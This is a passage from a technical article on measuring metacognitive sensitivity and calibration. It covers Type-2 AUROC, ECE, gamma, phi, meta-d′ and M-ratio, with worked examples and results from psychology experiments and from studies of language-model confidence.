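| B | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.16 | 0.074 | 0.160 | 0.160 | 0.074 |
| C | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0 | 0 | 0.023 | 0.188 | 0.165 |
| C, halved | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.375 | 0.146 | 0.023 | 0.188 | 0.311 |

Poor calibration is easier to repair than a failure to separate right answers from wrong ones. Given some answers marked right or wrong, one could learn to double the halved confidences, or to read B's 95% as 100% and its 60% as 0. No such rule would help A, because its answers all have the same confidence and would still have the same confidence after the correction. One common correction, temperature scaling, leaves the area unchanged when the readout is a single probability, as for the learned probes in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026).

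Real systems can come close to Model A. *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) applied temperature scaling to the confidence of language models. The fitted temperatures were mostly between 5 and 10, which lowered confidence on all questions and brought it nearer to accuracy. The ECE became competitive with that of the paper's own method, but the area remained poor. *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (2026) warns that ECE can be deceptively low whenever confidence collapses to a narrow range around average accuracy. *Towards Reliable Truth-Aligned Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (2026) reports both ECE and the area, and notes that a model can have an ECE of zero with an area of 0.5.

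### Phi, gamma and Type 2 d′

Psychologists have also measured metacognitive sensitivity in ways that do depend on overall confidence. To see how, take a participant in the face memory test with a d′ of 2.0 and a neutral criterion, who gets 84% right. Suppose that the participant's confidence is the distance between the memory signal and the criterion, but that they report only "high" or "low". The table shows what happens as they demand a greater distance, in standard deviations, before reporting "high":

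| Distance for "high" | Share rated "high" | Phi | Gamma | Type 2 d′ | Area from the two ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 76% | 0.34 | 0.73 | 1.12 | 0.70 |
| 1.0 | 52% | 0.33 | 0.79 | 1.30 | 0.73 |
| 1.5 | 31% | 0.26 | 0.87 | 1.42 | 0.66 |
| 2.0 | 16% | 0.18 | 0.93 | 1.50 | 0.59 |

The participant's memory and sense of certainty are the same in every row, and only the willingness to say "high" differs. If the participant reported the distance itself, the area would be 0.80 in every row.

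Phi is the Pearson correlation between correctness and confidence, with each coded as 0 or 1. It can reach 1 only if the share of "high" ratings equals the share of correct answers. In the bottom row, 84% of the answers are correct but only 16% are rated "high", so most correct answers must be rated "low". Even if the participant never rated an error "high", phi could not exceed 0.19.

The Goodman–Kruskal gamma compares pairs of one correct and one wrong answer, as the area does. If the correct answer has higher confidence in C pairs and the wrong one in D pairs, then

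gamma = (C − D) / (C + D)

The psychologist Thomas Nelson recommended gamma in 1984, partly because it assumes only that the ratings have an order. *Measures of Metacognition on Signal-Detection Theoretic Models* (Barrett, Dienes and Seth, 2013) cites a count in which half of 64 metacognition articles from 2000 to 2008 followed his recommendation.

Without ties, gamma equals 2 × area − 1. But gamma leaves out tied pairs, while the area counts each as half. In the bottom row of the table, 81% of the pairs are ties. Gamma uses only the other 19%, most of which pair a very confident correct answer with an unconfident error, so its value is 0.93.

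Higham and Higham (2018), in *New improved gamma*, show the same effect with an invented participant who predicts which of 50 word pairs they will remember, and then recalls 30 of them. There are 600 pairs of a recalled and a forgotten item. Merging the participant's predictions into fewer bins creates more ties:

| Bins | C | D | Ties | Gamma | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 554 | 28 | 18 | 0.904 | 0.938 |
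| 5 | 540 | 24 | 36 | 0.915 | 0.930 |
| 2 | 425 | 15 | 160 | 0.932 | 0.842 |

Gamma rises as the data become coarser, while the area falls. Higham and Higham propose computing gamma from the area instead. They compared the two methods in 36 simulated experiments, each with 100,000 participants and a known true value. The method based on the area came closer to that value in 31 of them. It did worst when participants gave high ratings freely, because the ROC curve then had few points in its most curved part.

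Type 2 d′ rises down the table because it wrongly assumes that correct answers and errors form two bell curves of equal width. The participant's criterion cuts each underlying bell curve in two. The correct answers are the larger piece, which contains the peak. The errors are the tail on the other side, so they are most common at the criterion and become rarer with distance. For this participant, distance from the criterion has a mean of 1.29 and a standard deviation of 0.79 for correct answers, against 0.53 and 0.45 for errors. No stretching or squeezing of the confidence scale turns both pieces into bell curves of equal width.

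Barrett and colleagues calculated how much Type 2 d′ can vary with the criterion and confidence thresholds when Type 1 d′ is 1. It was 0.40 when the criterion was neutral and nearly all answers had high confidence. It was 0.95 for another choice of criterion and thresholds, neither extreme enough to produce rates near 0 or 1. Other choices made it negative, or larger than the Type 1 d′. With a neutral criterion, it was highest for an observer who almost never reported high confidence.

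The last column of the participant's table shows that metacognitive bias can affect the area too. *Measuring metacognitive performance* describes the area as insensitive to this bias, and *The future of metacognition research* calls it "bias-free". That is true if bias only changes the numbers attached to the same ordering. But a person who puts most answers at one end of a coarse scale creates ties, which can change the area.

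Rahnev (2025), in *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition*, measured the effect on real data by shifting the confidence ratings from three experiments towards the high or the low end of the scale. On average, the shift towards high confidence raised phi by 0.81 standard deviations and the area by 0.51, and lowered gamma by 0.61. The area changed only because the recoding merged some different ratings. Studies that compare people or models with different habits of confidence should therefore collect ratings on a fine scale and check that the answers spread out over it.

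### When calibration is needed

Calibration matters when someone uses the stated probability itself to weigh costs and benefits. Suppose that acting on a correct answer gains G and acting on a wrong one costs L. Acting on an answer with probability p of being correct pays off on average if pG > (1 − p)L, which means

p > L / (G + L)

If a correct answer gains 1 and an error loses 4, the threshold for acting on an answer is 0.8. Someone using Model C would act on answers with confidence 0.9, gaining 0.5 per answer on average, and ignore those at 0.6. After the halving, the area is still 0.70, but no answer reaches 0.8, so a user who took the numbers at face value would discard all of them.

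The penalty for errors also affects the choice between Models A and B. When the penalty is 4, a user of A acts on every answer and gains 0.5 per question, while a user of B acts only on the answers with 95% confidence and gains 0.8. If the penalty is 1, the confidence threshold for acting falls to 0.5. The user of A gains 0.8 per question, but the user of B now also acts on the answers with 60% confidence, all of which are wrong, and gains only 0.6. Whether the model with the better ECE is the wrong choice therefore depends on the penalty and on whether the user knows how to correct B's confidence values.

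Often the order of the confidence scores is enough. A team with time to check 100 answers out of 1,000 can take the 100 with the lowest confidence without knowing the probability that any of them is wrong. Someone with marked examples can also choose a threshold by trying several, as the Dutch mammography researchers did with half of their data. Some confidence scores were never meant as probabilities. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) evaluated language models' stated confidence and the agreement among several sampled answers. It used AUROC instead of ECE or the Brier score because stated confidence is often on the wrong scale and agreement among a few samples can take only a few values.

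## Why accuracy and difficulty still affect the measure

Type-2 AUROC ignores the share of wrong answers and the overall level of confidence. This is probably why papers often describe it as independent of accuracy. For example, *K-Way Energy Probes for Metacognition Reduce to Softmax* describes Type 2 analysis as measuring how well confidence separates correct from incorrect responses "independent of overall accuracy".

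Type-2 AUROC is only partly independent of accuracy. In the earlier example with five correct answers and three errors, replacing each error with ten copies would cut accuracy from 63% to 14%, but the area would still be 0.733. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) uses AUROC for this reason, since it compares outcomes with very different frequencies. For example, language models declined to answer between 6% and 83% of questions.

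But accuracy usually changes because the classes become easier or harder to tell apart, not because someone copies the errors. This changes the evidence behind both correct answers and errors, and therefore how well even the best possible confidence can separate the two.

### The Type 2 distributions

Galvin and colleagues worked out what the Type 2 task looks like for an observer with given Type 1 evidence. Suppose that signal and noise are equally common, and let s(x) and n(x) be the probabilities of evidence x under each. The observer responds "signal" when x is above a criterion c. The correct decisions are then the signals above c and the noise at or below it, and the errors are everything else:

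| | x above c | x at or below c |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of x given a correct decision | s(x) / 2P(correct) | n(x) / 2P(correct) |
| Probability of x given a wrong decision | n(x) / 2P(wrong) | s(x) / 2P(wrong) |

Each Type 2 distribution combines part of the signal distribution with part of the noise distribution, and the criterion c determines where the parts meet. The Type 2 task therefore depends on the criterion as well as on the evidence.

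The best possible confidence is the probability that the decision is correct given x. From the table, this is s(x) / [s(x) + n(x)] when x is above the criterion and n(x) / [s(x) + n(x)] when it is below. Ranking decisions by this probability gives the largest type-2 AUROC that the evidence allows.

Galvin and colleagues illustrate the theory with a dice game. Someone rolls three dice and tells the player only the total. Two of the dice are ordinary, and the third has a 0 on three faces and a 3 on the other three. The player has to say whether the third die shows 0 or 3. There are 72 equally likely outcomes, 36 for each answer.

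With a criterion of 8, the player says "0" for totals up to 8 and "3" for higher totals, and is right in 52 of the 72 outcomes. Grouping the totals by the chance that the answer is correct gives:

| Total | Correct outcomes | Wrong outcomes | Chance of being correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2–4 or 13–15 | 12 | 0 | 100% |
| 5 or 12 | 8 | 2 | 80% |
| 6 or 11 | 10 | 4 | 71% |
| 7 or 10 | 12 | 6 | 67% |
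| 8 or 9 | 10 | 8 | 56% |

There are 52 × 20 = 1,040 pairs of a correct and a wrong outcome. If the player's confidence follows the last column, the correct outcome ranks higher in 724 of them, counting each tie as half a pair. The best possible Type-2 AUROC is therefore 724/1,040, or 0.696.

The ordinary area for the same game, which compares the totals of rolls with a 3 and rolls with a 0, is 0.801. A player who scores 0.696 on the Type 2 task has used the total perfectly. The errors are hard to spot because they occur only when the total points to the wrong answer, and the same total can also occur when it points to the right one.

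### How the two areas are related

In a symmetric two-class task, a simple identity links the ordinary area to the Type 2 area. The identity requires the signal and noise distributions to be mirror images, the criterion to lie midway between them, and confidence to increase with the distance between the evidence and the criterion. The observer is then right with the same probability p in both classes.

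Draw one signal example and one noise example at random. The ordinary area is the probability that the signal example has the stronger evidence. There are four cases:

| Decision on signal example | Decision on noise example | Probability of the case | Chance that the signal example has stronger evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | p² | 1 |
| Correct | Wrong | p(1 − p) | Type-2 AUROC |
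| Wrong | Correct | p(1 − p) | Type-2 AUROC |
| Wrong | Wrong | (1 − p)² | 0 |

If both decisions are correct, the signal example is above the criterion and the noise example is below it, so the signal example has the stronger evidence. If both are wrong, the positions are reversed.

In the second row, both examples are above the criterion. The signal example has the stronger evidence if it lies further from the criterion, which means that the correct decision has more confidence than the wrong one. In the third row, both are below the criterion, and the signal example has the stronger evidence if it lies closer to the criterion. Again, this means that the correct decision has more confidence. Because the task is symmetric, correct decisions have the same distribution of confidence in both classes, and so do errors. The chance in both rows is therefore the Type-2 AUROC. Adding up the cases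 gives:

Ordinary area = p² + 2p(1 − p) × Type-2 AUROC

The dice game satisfies the conditions. The average total is 7 with a 0 and 10 with a 3, so a player who separates 8 from 9 is cutting at the midpoint, 8.5. Accuracy is 52/72, or 0.722, so the right-hand side is 0.522 + 0.401 × 0.696 = 0.801, as it should be.

If the evidence follows two bell curves of equal width, the ordinary area is Φ(d′/√2) and the accuracy is Φ(d′/2). The identity then gives the Type 2 area:

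| d′ | Accuracy | Ordinary area | Average distance from criterion, correct | Average distance from criterion, wrong | Type-2 AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 1.01 | 0.64 | 0.66 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.92 | 1.29 | 0.53 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.98 | 1.64 | 0.44 | 0.90 |

The observer in each row uses the evidence perfectly, both to decide and to rate confidence. The area rises from 0.66 to 0.90 only because the task gets easier. As the curves move apart, correct decisions lie further from the criterion and the remaining errors lie closer to it.

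A classifier can therefore have a higher Type-2 AUROC than another while making worse use of its evidence. Under this model, a classifier with 69% accuracy and a Type-2 AUROC of 0.66 already has the best confidence readout its evidence allows, while one with 93% accuracy and a Type-2 AUROC of 0.80 could still improve its readout using the same evidence.

The Type 2 area depends on how the evidence varies among the answers, and accuracy gives only partial information about that. Suppose the evidence has only two values, one favouring each class. Every decision is then equally far from the criterion, so the Type 2 area is 0.5 whether the observer is right 60% or 99% of the time. The identity gives the same result, because the ordinary area for such evidence is p.

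### Moving the criterion

The dice player may have reasons not to use a criterion of 8. If missing a 3 costs more than wrongly announcing one, the player should say "3" more readily, like the caller who reports a doubtful flare. Here is the best possible area for three policies:

| Player says "3" for | Correct outcomes out of 72 | Accuracy | Best possible Type-2 AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Totals above 8 | 52 | 72% | 0.696 |
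| Totals above 5 | 45 | 62.5% | 0.785 |
| Every total | 36 | 50% | 0.801 |

The area rises as accuracy falls, even though the player has the same information in every row, because the additional errors are easy to recognise. For example, a player who answers "3" when the total is 6 can work out that the answer is wrong in five cases out of seven. In the last row, the answer is correct exactly when the die shows 3, so judging one's own answer is the same task as judging the die, and the two areas are equal.

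Barrett and colleagues found the same dependence for bell curves with a d′ of 1. With a neutral criterion, the best possible Type 2 curve lies below the ordinary ROC curve. When they made the criterion more conservative by 2.5 standard deviations, the two curves almost coincided. This shift raises the best possible Type 2 area from 0.66 to 0.76, while accuracy falls from 69% to 51%. They took this as a reason to doubt that ROC curves measure metacognitive sensitivity well.

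These figures assume that confidence can indicate that one's own answer is probably wrong. Confidence based on distance from the criterion can't do this, and then a biased criterion may lower the area instead. Participants A and B from the memory test both have a d′ of 2.0. If confidence is distance from the criterion, A, whose criterion is neutral, has an area of 0.80, and B, who says "old" too readily, has 0.75. B's criterion is at the peak of the curve for new faces, so the new faces that B correctly calls "new" are on average no further from it than the ones B wrongly calls "old". If B's confidence were the actual probability of being correct, the area would be 0.89.

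A prompt can move a language model's criterion in the same way. In *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, GPT-5 made two-way judgments about sentences, and some prompts included a warning that one answer carried a high risk. The model's criterion was below −0.6 when the warning concerned one answer and above 0.6 when it concerned the other. These experiments did not collect confidence ratings, but shifts of this size could change the Type 2 area even if the model's ability to discriminate stayed the same. When two prompts give different areas, it is therefore worth checking whether they also changed how often the model chose each answer.

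### Accuracy and area in real models

The same paper measured how closely Type-2 AUROC follows d′. GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508 each did three tasks: judging whether a sentence was positive or negative, whether it came from speech or writing, and whether someone had deleted a "the" from it. Each model did 20,000 trials of the first task and 10,000 of each of the others, and rated its confidence from 1 to 5. The rank correlation between the two measures was 0.9.

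For GPT-5 and DeepSeek, the area varied from task to task along with d′, while a measure corrected for d′ showed no significant difference between tasks. DeepSeek's area for judging sentiment was higher than Mistral's for telling speech from writing, but Mistral scored higher on the corrected measure. When the models did the same task, differences in area mostly agreed with the corrected measure. Their d′ was usually similar, so it was less likely to distort the comparison. Rahnev's 2025 assessment, discussed in the next section, tests how well corrections for d′ work.

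Li and Steyvers found a correlation of 0.84 between accuracy and Type-2 AUROC across language models on CosmosQA, a reading test for which they used 10,000 questions with six options each. Three versions of Meta's Llama were exceptions, with low accuracy but high Type-2 AUROC.

Nazzal also ran the test on Alzheimer's disease and depression with other OpenAI models. The weakest, gpt-5-nano, had an accuracy of 71.3% and an area of 0.644, against 94.4% and 0.919 for gpt-5. But gpt-4.1-mini was more accurate than gpt-5, at 96.3%, and had an area of only 0.786. The difference between their areas could easily be chance, because gpt-5 made only six errors and gpt-4.1-mini only four, so it is weak evidence that a more accurate model can have worse metacognition. The area could not be calculated for the newer gpt-5.5, because it made no errors.

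Image classifiers show a less regular pattern. Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023), in *What Can We Learn From The Selective Prediction And Uncertainty Estimation Performance*, tested 523 classifiers on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They wanted to compare classifiers of very different accuracy, and argued that AUROC can effectively "normalize" such differences. Across all the classifiers, the rank correlation between accuracy and AUROC was 0.03.

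Within families of similar networks, however, the correlation between accuracy and area was often strong, and its sign depended on the family. Larger and more accurate networks had higher areas in the DLA family but lower ones in the XCiT family. The overall correlation is near zero because it combines families with opposite relationships, so it does not show that accuracy and area are unrelated.

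Better training can make the evidence clearer on every image, which should raise the area, as in the table for bell curves. It can also correct the errors that were easy to spot and leave the ones that look like correct answers, which lowers the area. A classifier can also raise its area by making extra errors with very low confidence. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation* (2019) warns that AUROC can mislead when the scores come from different classifiers, each with its own errors.

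### Mixing easy and hard items

So far, every item in a task has been equally difficult. Now suppose a classifier gets 95% of the items right in the easy half of a test and 60% in the hard half. Its confidence is "high" for every easy item and "low" for every hard one, so it gives no information about which answers within either half are wrong.

The easy half contains 61% of the correct answers but only 11% of the errors. A random correct answer therefore has higher confidence than a random error 54% of the time and ties with it 41% of the time, so the area is 0.75. Within each half, all the answers have the same confidence, so the area is 0.5.

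The classifier's overall accuracy is 77.5%. If the evidence followed bell curves and every item were equally difficult, an observer with that accuracy who used the evidence perfectly would have a type-2 AUROC of 0.74. A classifier that only recognises which half of a mixed test is hard can therefore score higher than one with perfect metacognition on a test of uniform difficulty.

There is a general formula behind this example. Suppose that confidence ranks answers by their actual chance of being correct. Take two random answers whose chances are q_1 and q_2, where q_1 is at least as large as q_2. The first is right and the second wrong with probability q_1(1 − q_2), which puts the pair in the right order. The reverse happens with probability q_2(1 − q_1). The difference between these probabilities is q_1 − q_2. Since exactly one of two random answers is right with probability 2p(1 − p),

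Type-2 AUROC = ½ + Δ / [4p(1 − p)]

where p is overall accuracy and Δ is the average of q_1 − q_2 over random pairs. In the example, half of all pairs combine an easy item with a hard one, so Δ is half of 0.35, or 0.175. This gives 0.5 + 0.175/0.6975, or 0.75.

So for a given accuracy, the best possible area depends only on how much the chance of being correct varies between answers. This variation can come from noise in the observer's evidence, as in the memory test, or from the choice of questions, and it has the same effect in the formula either way.

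Rahnev and Fleming describe an extreme case in which half the trials show a pattern at zero contrast, which nobody can see, and the other half show it at full contrast, which nobody can miss. People would get 50% of the first half right and all of the second, for an overall accuracy of 75%. They could also easily tell which half a trial belonged to. The formula gives an area of 0.83. If every trial instead had the same intermediate contrast, and accuracy were still 75%, the best possible area would be 0.71, assuming bell curves.

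Less extreme mixtures are common in psychology, because many experiments adjust the difficulty as they go along in order to keep everyone at the same accuracy. Rahnev and Fleming wanted to know whether this affects estimates of metacognition. They reanalysed an experiment with 32 people, excluding one whose d′ was unusually high. On each trial, people saw two displays of six striped patches. All the patches had a contrast of 20%, except for one in one of the displays, which had a higher contrast. People said which display contained it and rated their confidence. The contrast of this patch went down after two correct answers in a row and up after an error, in steps of 3 percentage points. (The paper describes the two directions the wrong way round.)

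For each person, Rahnev and Fleming computed the area from three sets of trials:

- the trials with that person's most frequent contrast, about 122 on average
- those trials plus the ones with the two neighbouring contrasts, about 320
- all 500 trials

d′ did not differ significantly between the sets, but the area increased with the range of contrasts. On average it was 0.034 higher for all the trials than for the single contrast (95% confidence interval roughly 0.012 to 0.056). The other four measures tested also increased, including one meant to correct for task performance.

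Rahnev and Fleming also found that people who had experienced more variable contrasts showed a larger increase in area, with a correlation of 0.43. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the increase is the area for all trials minus the area for the single contrast, so anything that lowers the second number raises the increase. People with more variable contrasts did tend to have lower areas at the single contrast (the correlation was −0.64). Perhaps people with poor metacognition answer more erratically, which makes the contrast fluctuate more, or perhaps a changing contrast disrupts the way people use the confidence scale, even on trials of average difficulty. Rahnev and Fleming consider both explanations but cannot tell from their data which is right. The main result does not depend on the answer, as it agrees with the arithmetic and with an earlier experiment that mixed up to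 three contrasts in equal numbers.

An increase of 0.034 is small, but the experiment was designed to keep difficulty within a narrow range. Test sets for language models often mix questions that a model always gets right with questions it almost never gets right, so the effect is probably much larger on those sets.

Rahnev and Fleming recommend using a single level of difficulty or, failing that, computing the area separately for each level and averaging the results. They accept that some variation will remain, because people get tired, lose concentration and improve with practice. Nobody can make every photograph or exam question equally difficult.

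Mixing different kinds of items can also lower the area. *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* computed the Type 2 area only for items from an external source, because the models were less confident about items from an internal one, and the paper argues that including both would inflate the area. Separating them was sensible, but in the first experiment including both would have lowered the area, because the models got every internal item right and these items would have added correct answers with low confidence. The effect of combining groups depends on whether the more confident group is also the more accurate one.

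### Does tracking difficulty count as self-knowledge?

Rahnev and Fleming call the increase from mixed difficulty "metacognitive inflation", which implies that the single-contrast figure is the true one. They argue that an extreme mixture of difficulties would produce the same ratings from everyone, so all participants would appear to have the same excellent metacognition and the experiment could not measure differences between them. This is a good reason for psychologists who want to compare people to keep difficulty constant.

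The effect of difficulty on the measure is less of a problem for someone who wants to catch a classifier's errors, because it makes no difference to them whether the classifier detected its own mistakes or merely recognised hard questions. In the example with an easy and a hard half, checking only the low-confidence answers would find 89% of the errors. The area of 0.75 correctly describes how useful the confidence is on that mixture of questions, though it may not hold for another mixture.

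Whether the classifier knows something about itself is a separate question, and the answer depends partly on what makes an item difficult. A pattern with zero contrast is invisible to everyone, so an onlooker could supply the same confidence ratings as the participant. But some questions are hard for one model and easy for another. Confidence can track those differences only if it reflects something about the particular model, and it seems reasonable to call this self-knowledge. One test is to build a second confidence score from the share of other models that get each question wrong. If the model's own confidence separates its errors no better than this score does, the area is little evidence that the model has any special knowledge of itself.

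A stricter test is to have the model answer the same question several times and see whether its confidence is higher when it is right. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two questions and ten responses to each. The model gets nine right on the first question and one right on the second. Its certainty is 1 for every response to the first question and 0 for every response to the second. The type-2 AUROC is 0.9 across all 20 responses but 0.5 within each question, so certainty doesn't help choose between two responses to the same question.

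To see how far real models resemble this example, Zhou and colleagues tested five models that write out their reasoning before answering. The questions came from two years of AIME, a mathematics competition, and from GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. They computed four certainty scores from the probabilities that the model assigned to possible next tokens, averaged over the whole response. They then asked two things:

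- Within questions, how often does a correct response have higher certainty than a wrong response to the same question? This is a Type-2 AUROC for each question, averaged over the questions that had both kinds of response.
- Between questions, how often does the question that the model gets right more often also have the higher average certainty?

For every model, all four scores did better between questions than within them. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, all four were close to chance within questions. For three of the other models, two of the scores were near or below chance within questions. Only the small Gemma 4-E4B did comparatively well both within and between questions.

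The two figures are not perfectly comparable because the comparison between questions uses certainty averaged over many responses, which removes much of the noise in a single response's score. The averaging may therefore explain some of the gap, but it would not explain why certainty was sometimes no better than chance at picking out the correct responses to a question.

Most tests of language models can't reveal this problem because the model answers each question only once, so every pair of a correct answer and an error comes from two different questions. A model could have a type-2 AUROC of 0.8 on such a test without being able to tell a correct answer to a given question from a wrong one.

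Which ability matters depends on the use. Choosing the best of several responses, or rewarding a model in training for its more confident responses to a question, requires certainty to distinguish correct from incorrect responses to the same question. Deciding which questions deserve more effort only requires it to distinguish easier questions from harder ones. Zhou and colleagues found that information about a question's difficulty was available early in a response, while the weaker information about whether the response was correct was concentrated near the end. They used early certainty to decide how many responses to generate for each question, and late certainty to weight the responses' votes on the final answer. Compared with a simple majority vote among 256 responses, this cut generated tokens by 82.4% and raised accuracy slightly, from 78.71% to 79.54%. Most of the benefit was the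 saving in tokens, which came from identifying the hard questions. The gains from weighting the votes varied by model.

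## Corrections for task performance: meta-d′, ratios and information measures

The Type-2 AUROC of an observer who uses the evidence perfectly rises with d′. To compare people or tasks with different d′, psychologists work out what signal detection theory predicts from each person's Type 1 performance and compare the actual confidence ratings with that prediction. This measures metacognitive efficiency, which is a person's metacognitive sensitivity relative to what their Type 1 performance allows.

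### Fitting meta-d′

The most widely used correction is based on meta-d′, the d′ that an ideal observer would need to produce the observed confidence ratings. Maniscalco and Lau introduced the method in 2012 and describe it in full in *Signal Detection Theory Analysis of Type 1 and Type 2 Data* (2014). The method is for tasks with two kinds of stimulus and two responses, such as the face memory test.

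Suppose participant A, who has a d′ of 2.0 and a neutral criterion, sees 1,000 old faces and 1,000 new ones. A gets 841 of each right. For each set of faces, A reports high confidence in 497 of the 841 correct answers (59%) and in 56 of the 159 errors (35%).

The ideal observer in the model responds "old" when the evidence is above the criterion c, and reports high confidence in that answer when the evidence is also above a stricter criterion k. With the two bell curves centred at d′/2 and −d′/2, the rates for "old" responses are:

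Type 2 hit rate = [1 − Φ(k − d′/2)] / [1 − Φ(c − d′/2)]

Type 2 false alarm rate = [1 − Φ(k + d′/2)] / [1 − Φ(c + d′/2)]

Each denominator is the share of old or new faces that the observer calls "old", and each numerator is the share that the observer calls "old" with high confidence. The formulas for "new" responses are the same, with "old" and "new" swapped throughout.

The fit looks for the d′ at which these formulas reproduce A's ratings. For each d′ in the table, k is set so that the ideal observer has high confidence in 59% of correct answers, as A does:

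| d′ of the ideal observer | k | High confidence in errors |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 1.01 | 14% |
| 1.5 | 0.86 | 24% |
| 1.0 | 0.73 | 35% |
| 0.5 | 0.63 | 48% |

A's 35% matches the third row, so A's meta-d′ is 1.0. The M-ratio is meta-d′ divided by the actual d′, which is 1.0/2.0, or 0.5. An M-ratio of 1 would mean that A's confidence was as good as A's d′ allows. The difference measure, M-diff, is meta-d′ minus d′, which is −1.0 for A.

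With more than two confidence levels, usually no single d′ reproduces all the rates exactly. The fit then chooses the meta-d′ and the confidence criteria that make the data most probable, by maximising

Σ n(y, s, r) log P(y | s, r)

Here n(y, s, r) is the number of times the person gave confidence rating y after stimulus s and response r, and P is the model's probability of that rating.

The fit also needs a Type 1 criterion for the ideal observer. Maniscalco and Lau keep c/d′ the same as in the data. If someone has a d′ of 3 and a criterion of 1, an ideal observer with a d′ of 1 gets a criterion of 1/3. Leaving the criterion at 1 would make the ideal observer far more biased than the person, because the centre of its signal curve is at only 0.5.

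To illustrate the method, Maniscalco and Lau simulated 10 million trials by an observer with a d′ of 2. They added random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to the evidence before the observer used it to rate confidence. The fitted meta-d′ was 1.07, for an M-ratio of 0.54. They knew that the added noise had made the confidence ratings poor, but other causes could produce the same meta-d′, so they call the measure descriptive rather than explanatory.

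The M-ratio can also exceed 1, for example if people notice a mistake just after making it and lower their confidence. But mixing easy and hard trials can raise it as well. Rahnev warns against automatically reading a value below 1 as information lost between the decision and the confidence rating, or a value above 1 as information gained.

### Two responses, two curves

The method jointly fits separate Type 2 curves for "old" and "new" responses, which can lead to a different conclusion from Type-2 AUROC. For example, an ideal observer with a d′ of 2 might have high confidence whenever the evidence is at least 1 standard deviation from a neutral criterion. The Type 2 hit rate is then 0.59 and the false alarm rate 0.14. If the observer instead requires a distance of 1.5 for "new" responses but only 0.76 for "old" ones, the overall false alarm rate is still 0.14, but the hit rate falls to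 0.54.

This counts as worse sensitivity under type-2 AUROC but as a different choice of criteria under meta-d′. Maniscalco and Lau accept that either view can be reasonable. In practice, it does make errors harder to catch with one threshold applied to all of a classifier's confidence scores.

One can also fit a separate, response-specific meta-d′ for each response, which is useful when the two responses may rest on different kinds of evidence, as with "I saw something" and "I saw nothing". But a difference between the two values need not come from metacognition. Maniscalco and Lau showed in simulations that bell curves of unequal width produce much the same data. On the web page *Type 2 signal detection theory analysis using meta-d'*, which includes code for the method, Maniscalco recommends assuming equal widths unless one can measure the Type 1 curve without confidence ratings, for example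 by changing the payoffs.

### Unstable estimates

The M-ratio divides by an estimated d′, so it can take extreme values when d′ is small or there are few trials. *Measuring metacognitive performance* reports how often this happened in the Confidence Database, a public collection of experiments with confidence ratings. Among people with at least 400 trials and a d′ above 0.5, 2.4% had a negative M-ratio and 4% had one above 1.5. In studies with fewer than 200 trials per person, the figures were 4% and 10%.

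Fitousi (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Measures of Metacognitive Efficiency*, gives a more extreme example. Seventy people completed 160 trials each, judging whether two photographs showed the same person. Their average d′ was 1.01. After Fitousi excluded five people with a negative meta-d′, the average M-ratio was 2.83, with a standard deviation of 3.25. It is hard to believe that people's confidence was really almost three times as sensitive as their decisions.

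Stephen Fleming's hierarchical Bayesian version of the fit reduces this problem by estimating each person's M-ratio together with the distribution of M-ratios across the group. This moves extreme estimates based on little data closer to the rest of the group. It also gives a range of plausible values instead of a single number. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* used Fleming's code for its two-way tasks and found M-ratios between about 0.65 and 0.90.

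### Correcting the area directly

Rahnev applied the same idea to Type-2 AUROC without fitting a meta-d′. The method estimates d′ and all the criteria from the data, calculates the area that signal detection theory predicts from them, and either divides the observed area by the predicted area or subtracts the predicted area from the observed area.

The criterion for high confidence comes from the usual formula for c, with "old with high confidence" as the response. A gave this response to 49.7% of old faces and 5.6% of new ones, so the criterion is 0.80. An ideal observer with a d′ of 2.0 and this criterion would have a Type 2 hit rate of 0.69 and a false alarm rate of 0.23, and the area from these two ratings would be 0.73. A's actual area is 0.62, so the ratio of actual to ideal area is 0.85 and the difference is −0.11.

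The area ratio of 0.85 can't be compared directly with A's M-ratio of 0.5 because the two scales have different zero points. Useless confidence has an M-ratio of 0 but an area of 0.5, so its area ratio in this example would be 0.68. This baseline also falls as the task gets easier. If people rate confidence on a fine scale, it is 0.76 when d′ is 1 and 0.56 when d′ is 3, so someone who rated confidence at random would seem to have worse metacognition on the easier task.

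Subtracting 0.5 from both areas before dividing fixes the ratio's floor at 0 and gives A a ratio of 0.52. Without ties, this equals the observed gamma divided by the predicted gamma, because gamma is then 2 × area − 1. But on very hard tasks the denominator approaches zero, so this ratio, like the M-ratio, becomes unstable.

### Rahnev's test of 17 measures

Rahnev compared these corrections with other measures on six datasets from two-choice perception experiments in the Confidence Database. The comparison included five uncorrected measures: meta-d′, Type-2 AUROC, gamma, phi and the difference between average confidence in correct answers and in errors. It also included a ratio version and a difference version of each. Two more measures, meta-noise and meta-uncertainty, came from models of how people form confidence.

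To check validity, Rahnev deliberately made the ratings slightly worse, lowering confidence by one point on some correct trials and raising it by one point on some errors. A valid measure should fall as a result, and all 17 did, roughly in proportion to the number of altered trials. In one dataset, average meta-d′ fell from 1.14 to 0.98, 0.84 and 0.72 as the share of altered trials rose to 2%, 4% and 6%. This is a fairly easy test, since a measure can pass it and still be affected by things other than the link between confidence and correctness.

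The same procedure also gives each measure's precision, defined as the size of the fall divided by the measure's normal variation between sets of trials. With 2% of trials altered, the average fall was 0.35 standard deviations for sets of 50 trials and 1.04 for sets of 400. Most measures were about equally precise, but meta-uncertainty's precision was a little over half the average of the others.

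The table shows some of the other results:

| Measure | Effect of an easier task | Effect of higher overall confidence | Correlation with response bias | Split-half reliability | Test-retest reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type-2 AUROC | 2.29 | 0.51 | 0.18 | 0.89 | 0.73 |
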